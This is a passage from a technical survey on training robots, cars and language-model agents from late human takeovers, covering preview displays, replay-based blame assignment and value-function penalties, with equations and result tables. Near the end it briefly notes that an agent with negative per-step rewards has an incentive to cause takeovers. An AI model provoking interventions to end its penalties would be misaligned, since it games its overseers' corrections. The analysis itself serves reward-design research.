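$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error left after training. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the training pairs differ from those that the agent visits, and a longer $L$ reduces it. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the copied correction differs from what the human would really do in the predicted states, and it grows with $L$. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, an $L$ of four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

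Five students with driving licences took part in the human tests. After 10,000 steps of training, the PPL agent completed 76 per cent of its test drives, compared with 46 per cent for the next-best method. The humans drove for 2,900 of those steps with PPL and 4,900 with the next-best method. EIL, which marks the steps before a takeover as bad, completed 1 per cent of its test drives.

A neural network then replaced the human and, for every learning method, used the same forecast to decide when to take over. PPL reached 81 per cent with both parts of its training, 42 per cent with cloning alone and 4 per cent with the preference pairs alone, so early takeovers were not enough without the pairs. All of these tests were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume an expert who always demonstrates the right correction.

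In the kerb case, the forecast depends heavily on when the display updates. If it updates at step 100, the forecast continues the car's turn toward the kerb. At one degree of turn per step, the predicted path reaches the kerb, 60 centimetres away, within about eight steps, and the supervisor gets a clear warning. If the display updates at steps 95, 105 and 115 instead, the wheel is straight at each update. The forecast at step 105 shows the car about 26 centimetres closer to the kerb than at step 100, still well short of it.

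PPL also doesn't help with the steps before a late takeover. A takeover at step 120 adds pairs for steps 120 to 124, which are even closer to the kerb, and none for step 100. PPL helps credit assignment through its display, which can shorten the lag.

### Showing the robot's own plan

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, replace the repeated action with the policy's own plan. Their system, PHIL, works with policies that predict 30 movements (1.5 seconds) at a time. The robot carries out the first ten, then plans again. An operator wearing a headset sees the planned path displayed around the real robot and squeezes a trigger to take over.

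While the operator has control, the policy still plans every half second, but the robot does not follow the plans. PHIL pairs each displayed plan with the 30 movements the robot made from the same moment, and trains the policy to prefer those movements. Both halves of a pair begin in the same physical state, so PHIL does not need to assume that a correction remains right further ahead. However, it assumes that an operator who keeps control is rejecting every displayed plan except the last one before letting go. An operator who holds on a little longer than necessary would therefore mark good plans as bad.

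A preview of the policy's plan shortens the lag but does not remove it. Suppose the car's policy plans 15 steps ahead, updates every five steps, and already includes the steering error in its plan at step 95. That plan ends at step 109 with the car visibly off course, by about 17 centimetres. The supervisor from the earlier timetable needs 1.4 seconds to notice the drift, decide and move, so the takeover comes at step 109. The lag falls from 20 steps to nine, and the takeover comes before the last chance to intervene, but the car has already made the steering error. If the error first appears in the plan made at step 100, the same supervisor takes over at step 114.

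Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger on four physical tasks, such as folding a towel and cooking a carrot. PHIL's operator had the preview, while HG-DAgger's operator watched the robot without it. PHIL raised average success from 44.0 to 70.3 per cent with one kind of policy, and from 57.8 to 76.9 per cent with a pretrained vision-language-action model.

That comparison changes both the timing of the takeovers and the training method. A further experiment separated them, using few initial demonstrations and five episodes of corrections for each task. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

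| Training method | Operator without preview | Operator with preview | Three episodes without, two with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer the corrections to the rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The original policies had an average success rate of 16 per cent. Copying early corrections was barely better than copying ordinary ones, and on towel folding it was worse. Copying a mixture of both did almost as well as PHIL with previews throughout, perhaps because the policy learned something about both preventing mistakes and recovering from them. On the same mixture, the preference method's success rate fell sharply, to below that of the original policies, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. Each task's rate is based on 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the sharp fall occurred on all four tasks.

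Timing most clearly affected how the robots moved. Jiang and colleagues counted unnecessary recoveries, which are movements that would have repaired an error had there been one. Across 120 successful attempts, policies trained on corrections made without a preview showed 214 unnecessary recoveries, and policies trained on corrections made with a preview showed 21. Corrections made up roughly the same share of the training data in most settings. Late takeovers seem to teach policies to make recovery movements even when nothing has gone wrong, but these counts come only from successful attempts, and fewer recoveries did not reliably mean more successes.

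### Repairing a late label or intervening earlier

A repair can use existing logs. Bi and colleagues point to the many recorded interventions from partly automated cars, whose drivers never had a preview. However, no expert chose the new actions. If $M$ is wrong, or every saved policy makes the same mistake, a false example enters the training set, and the log contains no sign of the error.

An earlier takeover gives the learner real expert actions in states closer to the error. It works only for errors that appear in the forecast, and it requires a supervisor who watches both the forecast and the machine. Some early takeovers are also needless. PHIL's robots carried out only the first third of each plan before making a new one, so an operator may reject a movement that the robot would have replaced anyway. In the drawer-opening experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the robot learned less from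 immediate takeovers than from later ones.

None of these papers compares Backtracking or relabelling with a preview on the same errors, but the two approaches can work together. If a preview brings the kerb takeover forward to step 109, a queue of ten steps reaches back to step 99, and Backtracking no longer relies on a guess across two seconds. A method that locates the action at fault, such as Zhu and colleagues', could also help to set $M$.

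Some robots can avoid the choice by going back. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), the robot stores its last three seconds of states. When the operator presses a button, the robot goes back through them, and the operator demonstrates the right action from the earlier position. *ARMADA* (2025) also rewinds the robot before a correction, and reports that success rates rose by 25.9 per cent on average over three rounds, more than four times the gain with Sirius. In *RaC* (2025), the operator guides the arm back to a region familiar from the original demonstrations, which a coloured map marks on the camera image, and then shows the correct movement.

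With three seconds of memory, the supervisor in the kerb case could return to step 99 and drive straight. That is possible in a simulator, but a car on a road cannot retrace its path through moving traffic. A robot arm can undo only its own movements, so a mug that has fallen over stays on its side.

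## Finding the action at fault within a long window

When supervisors can be several seconds late, a window long enough to contain the action at fault also contains many harmless actions. In the kerb case, a 30-step window covers steps 90 to 119, and only one of those 30 actions caused the trouble. An engineer can look for that action statistically by comparing the window with driving that led to no takeover. The engineer can also run an experiment: return to an earlier step, change the action and check whether the takeover still happens.

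### Comparing stretches of driving

Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), a statistical method by Zhu and colleagues, learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for every state and action without labels for individual steps. It relies on the accumulated-error model, in which the supervisor takes over once the errors of the last $w$ steps add up to more than a tolerance $\alpha$. Under that model, the costs in a segment of $w$ steps sum to more than $\alpha$ if the segment ended in a takeover, and to at most $\alpha$ if it had no takeover.

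Supervisors' tolerance for error varies, so LfDI compares a segment with a takeover to one without only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant in the takeover segment. Suppose an attentive supervisor with a tolerance of 50 stops a car whose errors total 55, while a distracted one with a tolerance of 200 lets errors totaling 150 pass. The second drive was worse, and the rule excludes this pair. If the tolerance was instead 200 in the takeover segment and 50 in the other, the takeover segment must have had the larger total error, and the pair enters the training data. The two segments can come from different drives.

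To learn from these pairs, LfDI uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into the probability that one beats the other. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the summed costs of segments $A$ and $B$, the model's probability that $A$ is the costlier one is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{C_A}}{e^{C_A}+e^{C_B}},\qquad C_A=\sum_{(s,a)\in A}c(s,a)$$

When $A$ ended in a takeover and $B$ did not, training reduces $-\ln P(A\succ B)$. Each update raises the cost of every step in $A$ and lowers the cost of every step in $B$ by the same amount, which is proportional to $1-P$. If an action occurs once in each segment, the two changes cancel and its cost stays the same.

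In a three-step version of the kerb takeover, the car steers toward the kerb, holds the wheel straight close to the kerb, and brakes. In one quiet segment, a car dropping off a passenger holds the wheel straight close to the kerb, brakes, and straightens up. In another, the car goes straight in mid-lane for three steps. If all costs start at zero, then $P$ is one half and a single update of unit size changes the costs as follows.

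| Action | Takeover compared with the drop-off | Takeover compared with mid-lane driving |
|---|---|---|
| Steer toward the kerb | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hold the wheel straight near the kerb | 0 | +0.5 |
| Brake near the kerb | 0 | +0.5 |
| Straighten up beside the kerb | −0.5 | no change |
| Go straight in mid-lane | no change | −1.5 |

The drop-off, which drew no intervention, removes the blame from the braking and leaves it on the steering. Uneventful driving can't remove blame from any action near the kerb, because the car never goes there. The result also depends on where the segment without an intervention starts. If the drop-off segment began one step earlier, with the turn toward the kerb, the steering error would lose its blame too, unless the state recorded that the car had planned to stop.

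LfDI therefore finds actions that are more common before takeovers than elsewhere, some of which are only symptoms. In the log of 100 drifts, the car holds the wheel straight while drifting 14 times in each drive that ends in a takeover and never in a drive without one, so the cost of holding the wheel straight rises along with that of the steering error.

### Giving the cost a zero point

The comparisons settle only differences between costs. Adding the same number to the cost of every step changes both sums equally and leaves $P$ as it was. LfDI therefore adds a second loss, which uses the steps on which an expert was driving. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the expert's action $a^*$ and trains the cost function to output the size of the noise:

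$$\big(c(s,a^*+\epsilon)-\lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

The expert's own action then has a cost of about zero, and an action 5 degrees away has a cost of 5, if the log records steering in degrees. Where the expert demonstrated going straight in mid-lane, this loss already penalizes the policy for steering toward the kerb. It gives no direct guidance for states the expert never drove in, such as the middle of the drift, so the cost there has to come from the comparisons.

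Once the cost function is ready, Zhu and colleagues train the policy $\pi$ from scratch to reduce

$$c(s,\pi(s))^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a^*\rVert^2+\lambda_\pi\lVert\theta_\pi\rVert^2$$

The first term applies to all states, and the second, which is ordinary behaviour cloning, applies only where an expert acted. The third keeps the policy's parameters $\theta_\pi$ small. The log contains no expert action at step 100, so only the first of the first two terms applies there. It moves the policy toward a steering angle whose cost is near zero, without anyone having to supply the right angle by interpolation or relabelling.

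Because this loss squares the cost, it matters where the zero point lies. With the costs in the right-hand column of the table, going straight would incur a penalty of $(-1.5)^2=2.25$ and steering toward the kerb only 0.25, so the policy would prefer the error. This may be why LfDI fails without the noised-expert loss, though Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to too few constraints on the cost function.

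### How experts rate their own lateness

The comparison rule needs a tolerance for every takeover, and nobody can observe it. Zhu and colleagues ask the expert, who may answer right away or after all the driving is done. Four levels replace an estimate in seconds, because people are poor at giving exact numbers:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation or slight slowdown |
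| 2 | The agent will crash within ten steps, has slowed down substantially, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task |
| 3 | The agent is in a critical state, and only immediate action can save the run |
| 4 | The agent has already crashed, or the expert has control but cannot prevent the run from ending |

The levels describe how bad the situation had become, which is only loosely related to how long ago the mistake happened. In the kerb case, the car would have reached the kerb about 16 steps after the takeover if it had kept its speed. That is too far off for level 2 as worded, but a supervisor who judged the kerb to be close might not call it a minor mistake.

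Rating errors in either direction cause harm. If an expert rates a takeover as later than it was, LfDI compares it with quiet segments that may have been worse. If the expert rates it as earlier, the takeover enters fewer comparisons, all of them valid, but any quiet segments with the same low rating will look better than they were. An expert embarrassed about not paying attention has a reason to give a low rating.

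### Results in simulated traffic

The clearest test used a simulated four-lane highway where human experts supervised the car. Each test drive lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Distances are in the simulator's units.

| Method | Distance | Share of drives terminated |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 |
| LfDI with several cost functions instead of one | 970 | 0.28 |
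| LfDI without extra unsupervised drives | 833 | 0.50 |
| LfDI with imprecise lateness labels | 706 | 0.58 |
| LfDI without the noised-expert loss | 381 | 0.99 |
| Noised-expert loss and direct human comparisons of segments | 513 | 0.83 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 |
| Noised-expert loss alone | 381 | 0.84 |
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 |

LfDI drove 82 per cent further than HG-DAgger and terminated less than half as often, at a slightly lower speed. It needed both of its losses, since with either one alone it did worse than HG-DAgger. Part of the gain came from also training on drives that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those drives, LfDI still went much further than HG-DAgger.

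In testing EIL, Zhu and colleagues counted a step as good only if it fell outside the 30 steps before a takeover, because EIL did poorly under the other labellings they tried. The resulting policy was the fastest of those compared but never completed a drive. They attribute this to late takeovers, which lead EIL to treat risky steps as good.

Lateness ratings matter. For the imprecise labels, Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert's rating of what actually happened with the tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for before the drive. Distance fell by about a quarter but remained well above that of the other methods. They did not test ratings from experts who consistently judge their interventions to be more timely than they were, which could do more damage than random error.

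The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a simulated roundabout, LfDI completed 72 per cent of its drives and had 24 per cent terminated, while HG-DAgger completed 61 per cent and had 36 per cent terminated. At an intersection, LfDI and HG-DAgger completed about the same share (51 and 52 per cent). Their termination rates there were 40 and 45 per cent, a gap of little more than one standard deviation. On the simulated humanoid, with 150 interventions by a program, LfDI's average reward was 3,863, compared with 3,739 for the version with direct comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger, but the standard deviations were above 300.

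The highway run also used the most data, more than 2,200 interventions, which Zhu and colleagues give as one reason for its success. At one takeover a minute, a supervisor would need about 37 hours to produce that many, and would have to rate each one. All of these tests took place in simulation, and they measured how well the final policy drove, not whether the learned cost was highest at the actions at fault.

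### Changing the past in a replay

A simulator allows a direct test of fault by replay, and the number of replays depends on what the engineer changes.

One option is to replay from a chosen step with a competent controller taking all the remaining actions. If that controller can avoid the takeover from step 112, it can also avoid it from step 105, because it could repeat the recorded actions until step 112 and then do the same thing. The controller can therefore avoid the takeover from every step up to some point and from none after it, so the engineer can find that point by bisection, halving the range with each replay. For steps 100 to 119, suppose a replay from step 110 avoids the takeover, one from 115 does not, one from 112 does and one from 113 does not. After these four replays, the engineer knows that step 112 is the last from which the controller can avoid the takeover. A 20-step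 window never needs more than five replays.

The search for the action at fault replaces one action per replay and checks whether the takeover still happens. The results are not guaranteed to follow any order across steps. Replacing the action at step 100 prevents the takeover, but replacing the one at step 99 does not. A small correction at step 101 may also prevent it, or the policy may turn back toward the kerb. If a replacement at step 110 failed, one at step 100 or step 115 could still work. The engineer therefore has to try the steps one by one, and a search that starts at step 90 reaches the action at fault on its eleventh replay.

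Policies that choose actions at random make this harder. The kerb policy steered toward the kerb on only about one in a thousand mid-lane steps. If the engineer replays the drive from step 90 and lets the policy choose again, the error at step 100 will almost certainly not recur, and step 90 will seem to be at fault. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this problem for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools. He redraws each step many times and picks the latest one at which a new choice still clearly improves the outcome. That step resembles the last chance, except that the agent itself has to recover.

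In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a better control for finding the action at fault. For every replay with a changed action, they run a placebo replay from the same step with the original action, and subtract its success rate from that of the changed replay. At step 90 of the kerb drive, both replays would avoid the takeover, so the difference would be about zero. At step 100, the placebo replay starts with the steering error and usually ends in a takeover, while the changed one does not.

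Some runs fail only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so replacing one step at a time assigns the full blame to each. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic test with a known answer, the two faulty steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a harmless third step received about zero. He reports no accuracy figures for real agents.

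### Replays of language-model agents

Most of the evidence on replay comes from software because engineers can restore a database or a text conversation exactly. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, small language models handled refunds, recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. Other models then read 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action for each run. The original agent continued from each replacement five times. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them.

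In the placebo condition, the researchers restarted the agent at a random step with its original action, and it succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time without any help. Success also depended on which step was changed. One model raised success by 45.2 points when it could choose the step, and by 28.1 points when it had to change the last one.

An effective repair can come long after the first mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 can work, and so can correcting the amount at step 40. Either repair counts under their score, but only step 5 meets the definition of the action at fault.

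In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed runs, applying the known correct actions after each step to check whether the task's goal was still reachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while a correct finish was still possible.

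Before replay, researchers mostly relied on people reading logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 labelling tasks drawn from the failures of 127 multi-agent language-model systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success. This resembles the action at fault, but the definition, read literally, also corrects every later mistake, so an early slip would count as the decisive error even if the agents could have recovered from it.

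Three experts chose the decisive steps by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. They spent about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. One method, called binary search, only used a model to pick which half of the log contained the mistake, so it lacked the guarantee that bisection has with a competent controller.

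All three main methods did worst on long logs, with accuracy near zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. On logs from the hand-built systems, accuracy rose to between 34 and 43 per cent when an answer within five steps of the labelled one counted as right. These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may read logs better. But agreement with a label is a weak test. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step matched 67 to 96 per cent of the labels in their data, yet it did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

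### Correcting one step of a mathematical argument

Mathematical reasoning by a language model is even easier to replay, because restoring an earlier state only means deleting text. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) applies bisection to wrong solutions. The method cuts a solution in the middle and has a model complete the first half $k$ times. If no completion reaches the right answer, the search continues in the first half. Otherwise, it continues in the second. For a solution of $M$ steps, the number of completions grows with $k\log M$ instead of $kM$. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used the same rule to label a training set of 773,000 items.

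The search finds the last point from which the model can still succeed, though both papers call the result the first error. The two coincide only if the model never recovers from a mistake. A lucky recovery makes the search place the error too late in the solution, and a weak model's failure from a correct beginning makes it place the error too early.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, avoid the search by giving the model a reference solution. In their method, Intervention Training, a model with four billion parameters compares its own failed attempt with the reference, names the first wrong step and writes a single replacement for it. The same model then continues without the reference, as the policy does in the test for the action at fault. Yang and colleagues tried this on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, with 32 continuations for each:

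| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The steps before the error, plus the original wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| The steps before the error, with a fresh choice of next step | 31 | 0.073% |
| The steps before the error, plus a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| The steps before the error, plus a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

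Replacing the wrong step raised the success rate about 22-fold, but deleting it and letting the model choose again barely helped. The model may make an equivalent mistake whenever it reaches that point, in which case the step was at fault. Or the replacement may help because it contains information from the reference solution, regardless of where the attempt first went wrong. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but the remaining ones could still contain hints about the method.

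For training, they kept only replacements that had led to at least one correct continuation. They fine-tuned the model on the steps before the error and on the replacement, but not on anything after it. In the kerb case, this would mean copying the straight driving up to step 99 and a corrected step 100, and leaving out the run-up and the supervisor's recovery. On a sample of 235 training problems, this version solved 202, while a version that also copied the successful continuations solved 111.

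After Intervention Training, the model was trained further by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. On 40 hard olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy rose from 11.68 per cent for the original model to 25.62. The same reinforcement learning without Intervention Training reached 23.46, so most of the rise came from reinforcement learning alone. Across four sets of test problems, the advantage over plain reinforcement learning was between 1 and 5.5 points. The advantage was larger on the hard problems used in training, where the average reward was 28.83 against 13.47.

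## Carrying the penalty back through a value function

Reinforcement learning can trace blame to earlier actions without replaying the drive, which is impossible on a real road, or rating every takeover, which Zhu and colleagues' comparison of segments requires. The learner penalizes only the last step before each takeover, and a value function passes the penalty back to earlier steps. The designer does not have to choose a window or measure the supervisor's delay, but the penalty can fade or disappear before it reaches the action at fault.

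### A penalty for every intervention

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses no reward other than this penalty. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. They describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while a policy that tries to avoid takeovers has a reason to stay out of such situations.

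If the expert intervenes at step $t$, RLIF gives step $t-1$ a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the steps on which the expert drives. The learner then estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of rewards to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (A higher $Q$ is better here, unlike in EIL.) Leaving out some refinements, the update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

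where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. Updating an estimate from the estimate for the next state, without waiting for the full outcome, is called bootstrapping. Because $a'$ comes from the current policy, whatever the car actually did next, the method can learn from steps driven by older policies or by the human. This is known as off-policy learning. Luo and colleagues used an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, and changed only the rewards in its data.

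In the kerb case, the supervisor takes over at step 120, so the −1 falls on step 119, and the first update of that step lowers its value to −1. The next update of step 118 lowers its value to −0.99. If the learner updates the steps in driving order, each pass over the log moves the penalty back by one step, and it reaches step 100 on the twentieth pass. A neural network moves each estimate only part of the way toward its target at a time, but each update also changes its estimates for similar states.

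Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated control tasks, with programs as the experts. In the main version, the expert used a separate value function to judge the policy. It intervened with a probability of about 0.95 when its own action was better than the policy's by more than a set margin, and rarely otherwise. In another version, it intervened at random. The scores below are averages over three experts of different skill, and 100 is the score of a reference expert.

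| Task | RLIF, expert judges the action | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with poor experts. With an expert that scored about 20 on the walking task, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. Random interventions contain no information about the policy's mistakes, yet RLIF still scored 107 on walking when they came from the strongest expert, compared with 19 when they came from the weakest. With random interventions, the policy probably learned mainly from the expert's actions, which are also in the data.

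On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a clearance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success in seven rounds.

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\min\{\text{shortfall of the reference policy},\ \text{shortfall of the expert}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

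The reference policy underlies the expert's judgements, $\delta$ is the margin that triggers an intervention, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert and reference policies. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the expert's shortfall, whereas RLIF's also contains the reference policy's, so an expert who drives poorly but judges driving well can still train a good RLIF policy. The proof assumes that interventions are Markovian, which fits a supervisor who reacts at once. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) delayed the interventions in a simulated landing task, and RLIF's success rate collapsed.

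### How much blame reaches step 100

With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from the steering error at step 100 is $-0.99^{19}=-0.826$. The return from the braking at step 115 is $-0.99^{4}=-0.961$. A learner that ranked actions by their returns in this one drive would rate the correct braking as worse than the steering error.

The ranking is misleading because the two actions belong to different states. At step 115, the policy can choose between braking and coasting, but it can no longer choose to be in the middle of the lane. The useful quantity is the advantage,

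$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions the policy would take in state $s$. An action with a negative advantage is worse than what the policy usually does there.

The earlier log, in which the policy steered toward the kerb on about one in a thousand mid-lane steps, gives the numbers for the comparison. Counting only the first takeover, the value $V$ of being in the middle of the lane satisfies

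$$V=0.001\times(-0.826)+0.999\times0.99\,V$$

so $V$ is about −0.075. The table compares each logged action with an alternative in the same state. It assumes that a car that steers back takes two seconds to return to the middle of its lane.

| Step | Logged action | Value | Alternative | Value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Steer toward the kerb | −0.826 | Go straight | −0.074 | −0.75 |
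| 110 | Hold the wheel straight while drifting | −0.914 | Steer back | −0.06 | −0.85 |
| 115 | Brake | −0.961 | Coast | −0.961 | 0 |

The comparison assigns blame to the steering error and to the policy's earlier action of holding the wheel straight at step 110, when a correction would still have worked. It assigns none to the braking, because the supervisor takes over whether the car brakes or coasts at step 115.

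Pronovost and colleagues state the general rule that an action can draw no intervention and still not belong to any intervention-free policy, because it leads to states from which an intervention is unavoidable. Unlike a penalty on the last step alone, a value function can in principle detect such actions.

However, the comparison needs a value for the alternative. As with the delay densities, if the policy always braked near the kerb, the network has no data on coasting there and may overestimate its value. A supervisor who brakes at step 120 can again help, because the supervisor's steps carry no penalty and raise the value of braking near the kerb.

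Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 shrinks the penalty that reaches step 100 to $-0.9^{19}=-0.135$, although the steering still looks worse than going straight. The size of the difference matters because RLPD builds on soft actor-critic, which aims to choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness in the policy. With $\alpha=0.1$, a difference of 0.75 makes going straight about 1,800 times as likely as steering toward the kerb. The smaller factor leaves a difference of 0.134, which makes it only about four times as likely. The network's errors can also hide a small difference more easily.

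The discount applies per step, so a suitable factor depends on how often the machine acts. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, a two-second lag is 100 steps, and a factor of 0.99 leaves 37 per cent of the penalty. The robot would need a factor of about 0.998 to keep as much as the car does. The drawback is that the term $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound above grows from 100 at 0.99 to 500 at 0.998.

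### Takeovers that are already on their way

These calculations assume that the learner observes everything that affects the chance of a takeover. By step 115 the supervisor has already decided to take over, but no sensor records the decision. If the car's surroundings look ordinary at that moment, the learner cannot tell whether a takeover is pending.

Suppose the log contains 100 drifts like the one in the kerb case and 900 ordinary stops to let a passenger out, and the sensor readings at steps 115 to 119 are the same in both. The average penalty at step 119 is then −0.1 instead of −1. One-step bootstrapping passes this average back, so the steering error receives −0.083 instead of −0.826. It also wrongly penalizes the ordinary stops.

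The problem is worse if the policy corrects itself. Suppose it steers back into the middle of the lane by step 115, but the supervisor is already reaching for the wheel and takes over at step 120. The −1 then falls on going straight in mid-lane, an action the log contains 100,000 times. If 100 of those steps carry the penalty, the average is −0.001 per step, and the value of being in mid-lane settles at about −0.1. Steering toward the kerb leads back to mid-lane 15 steps later, so its value is $0.99^{15}\times(-0.1)=-0.086$, which makes the error look slightly better than going straight.

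One remedy is to include recent history in the state. If the state contains the last two seconds of positions and steering angles, the learner can distinguish a car that has just swerved from one that has driven straight, and can assign the penalty to the right history. ValueFormer's eight seconds of images serve a similar purpose. But each history occurs less often than each position, so the learner needs more data.

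Another remedy is to bootstrap less often. A multi-step return adds up the logged rewards for $H$ steps before it uses an estimate:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}+\gamma^{H}V(s_{t+H})$$

In the self-correcting drive, a return with $H=10$ carries the penalty from step 119 to step 110, when the car is still visibly off centre, and from there to step 100. It skips the misleading estimates at steps 115 to 119, so the steering error receives the full −0.826. With $H=5$, the chain passes through step 115, where the misleading estimate dilutes the penalty again.

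Long returns have a drawback too, because they include the effects of whatever the logged policy did next. A 20-step return from step 90 includes the steering error at step 100, so it lowers the estimated value of good driving a second before the mistake. One-step bootstrapping avoids this by using the value of the action the current policy would take at step 100, and an improved policy would go straight. Old logs contain many mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, and long returns count them against the actions that came before.

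*ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics and several universities, measured the effect of return length on a humanoid robot that erased marks from a whiteboard. The researchers trained its value function with multi-step returns and used the same number of steps to judge each sequence of actions. In 20 trials at each length, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time with 16 steps and 65 per cent with 50, a difference of three trials. The researchers attribute the drop to judgements that responded less to local progress. The experiment does not show what happens with a very short return, where a pending takeover would cause the most harm.

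### What follows the takeover

After step 120, the log contains the supervisor's recovery. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the destination. The supervisor steers the car back into its lane and the car reaches its destination, so the return from step 100 is the same as in a drive without a mistake. A learner that bootstraps across the takeover therefore credits the steering error with the supervisor's success.

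A penalty at the boundary prevents this. In RLIF, the target for step 119 is −1 plus the discounted value of the state at step 120. If the human returns the car to mid-lane in two seconds, that value is about −0.06 and the target is about −1.06, so the recovery does not offset the penalty.

*ROVE* uses a penalty of −500 and adds −1 for every ordinary step, without discounting. It places the penalty at the end of the operator's "adaptation" phase instead of at the takeover. People who take over a humanoid through a motion-capture suit often hesitate or pull back the hand before they make progress, and with an early penalty those movements count as part of the recovery. With 50-step returns, success was 65 per cent with the later penalty and 50 per cent with the earlier one, again a difference of three trials in 20. In the kerb case, the equivalent would be to place the penalty after the supervisor's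 first uncertain movements of the wheel. The steering error would still receive the full penalty because there is no discounting.

A simpler choice is to end the episode at the takeover, so that nothing the human does can affect the estimates. Reinforcement-learning software distinguishes two ways to do this:

| Treatment of the takeover | Target for the last step | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | −1 | No future rewards exist after this step |
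| Truncation | $-1+\gamma V(s')$ | The recording stops here, but the future still has value |

In the kerb case, the targets barely differ when 0 and −1 are the only rewards, but they differ much more when the learner also receives rewards on ordinary steps. Pronovost and colleagues encountered this with RIFT, their method for fine-tuning an existing policy using only emergency stops. RIFT combines the −1 for each stop with a penalty for departing from the original policy, so that the learner avoids interventions without forgetting the task.

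To test termination separately, they set the reward for interventions to zero. The policy trained with termination still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate in the simulated landing task collapsed. Ending the episode was itself a penalty because it cut off all the rewards the policy could have collected later. They therefore use truncation instead.

Even small rewards have this effect. If a car receives 0.01 for each step on which it drives as before, its discounted future reward is $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, so a termination lowers the return by as much as the takeover penalty does. If the reward for each step is negative instead, as in *ROVE*, an agent that treats takeovers as terminations has a reason to cause them, since a takeover ends the negative rewards.

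Truncation depends on a good estimate of $V(s')$, which is hardest to obtain at interventions, where the method needs it. The log contains no further steps after an emergency stop and only the human's steps after a takeover, so the value of letting the policy continue beside the kerb has to be extrapolated from other drives.

### A second agent that asks for help

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan try to reduce the lag itself. In their method, AGSA, a separate "gating agent" decides when to hand control to the human, so the human does not have to watch for trouble. The learning agent receives −1 on the step before each handover and 0 on its other steps. AGSA excludes the human's steps from training and treats the trajectory as ending at the handover, because the human may drive badly.

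The gating agent learns from two kinds of human feedback. At each request for help, the human reports whether the situation needed it. After driving for a fixed number of steps, they also say whether this stretch went better than their previous one. The gating agent turns these comparisons into a reward using the same Bradley-Terry model as LfDI, and combines that reward with the reports to estimate the long-term value of asking for help and of not asking.

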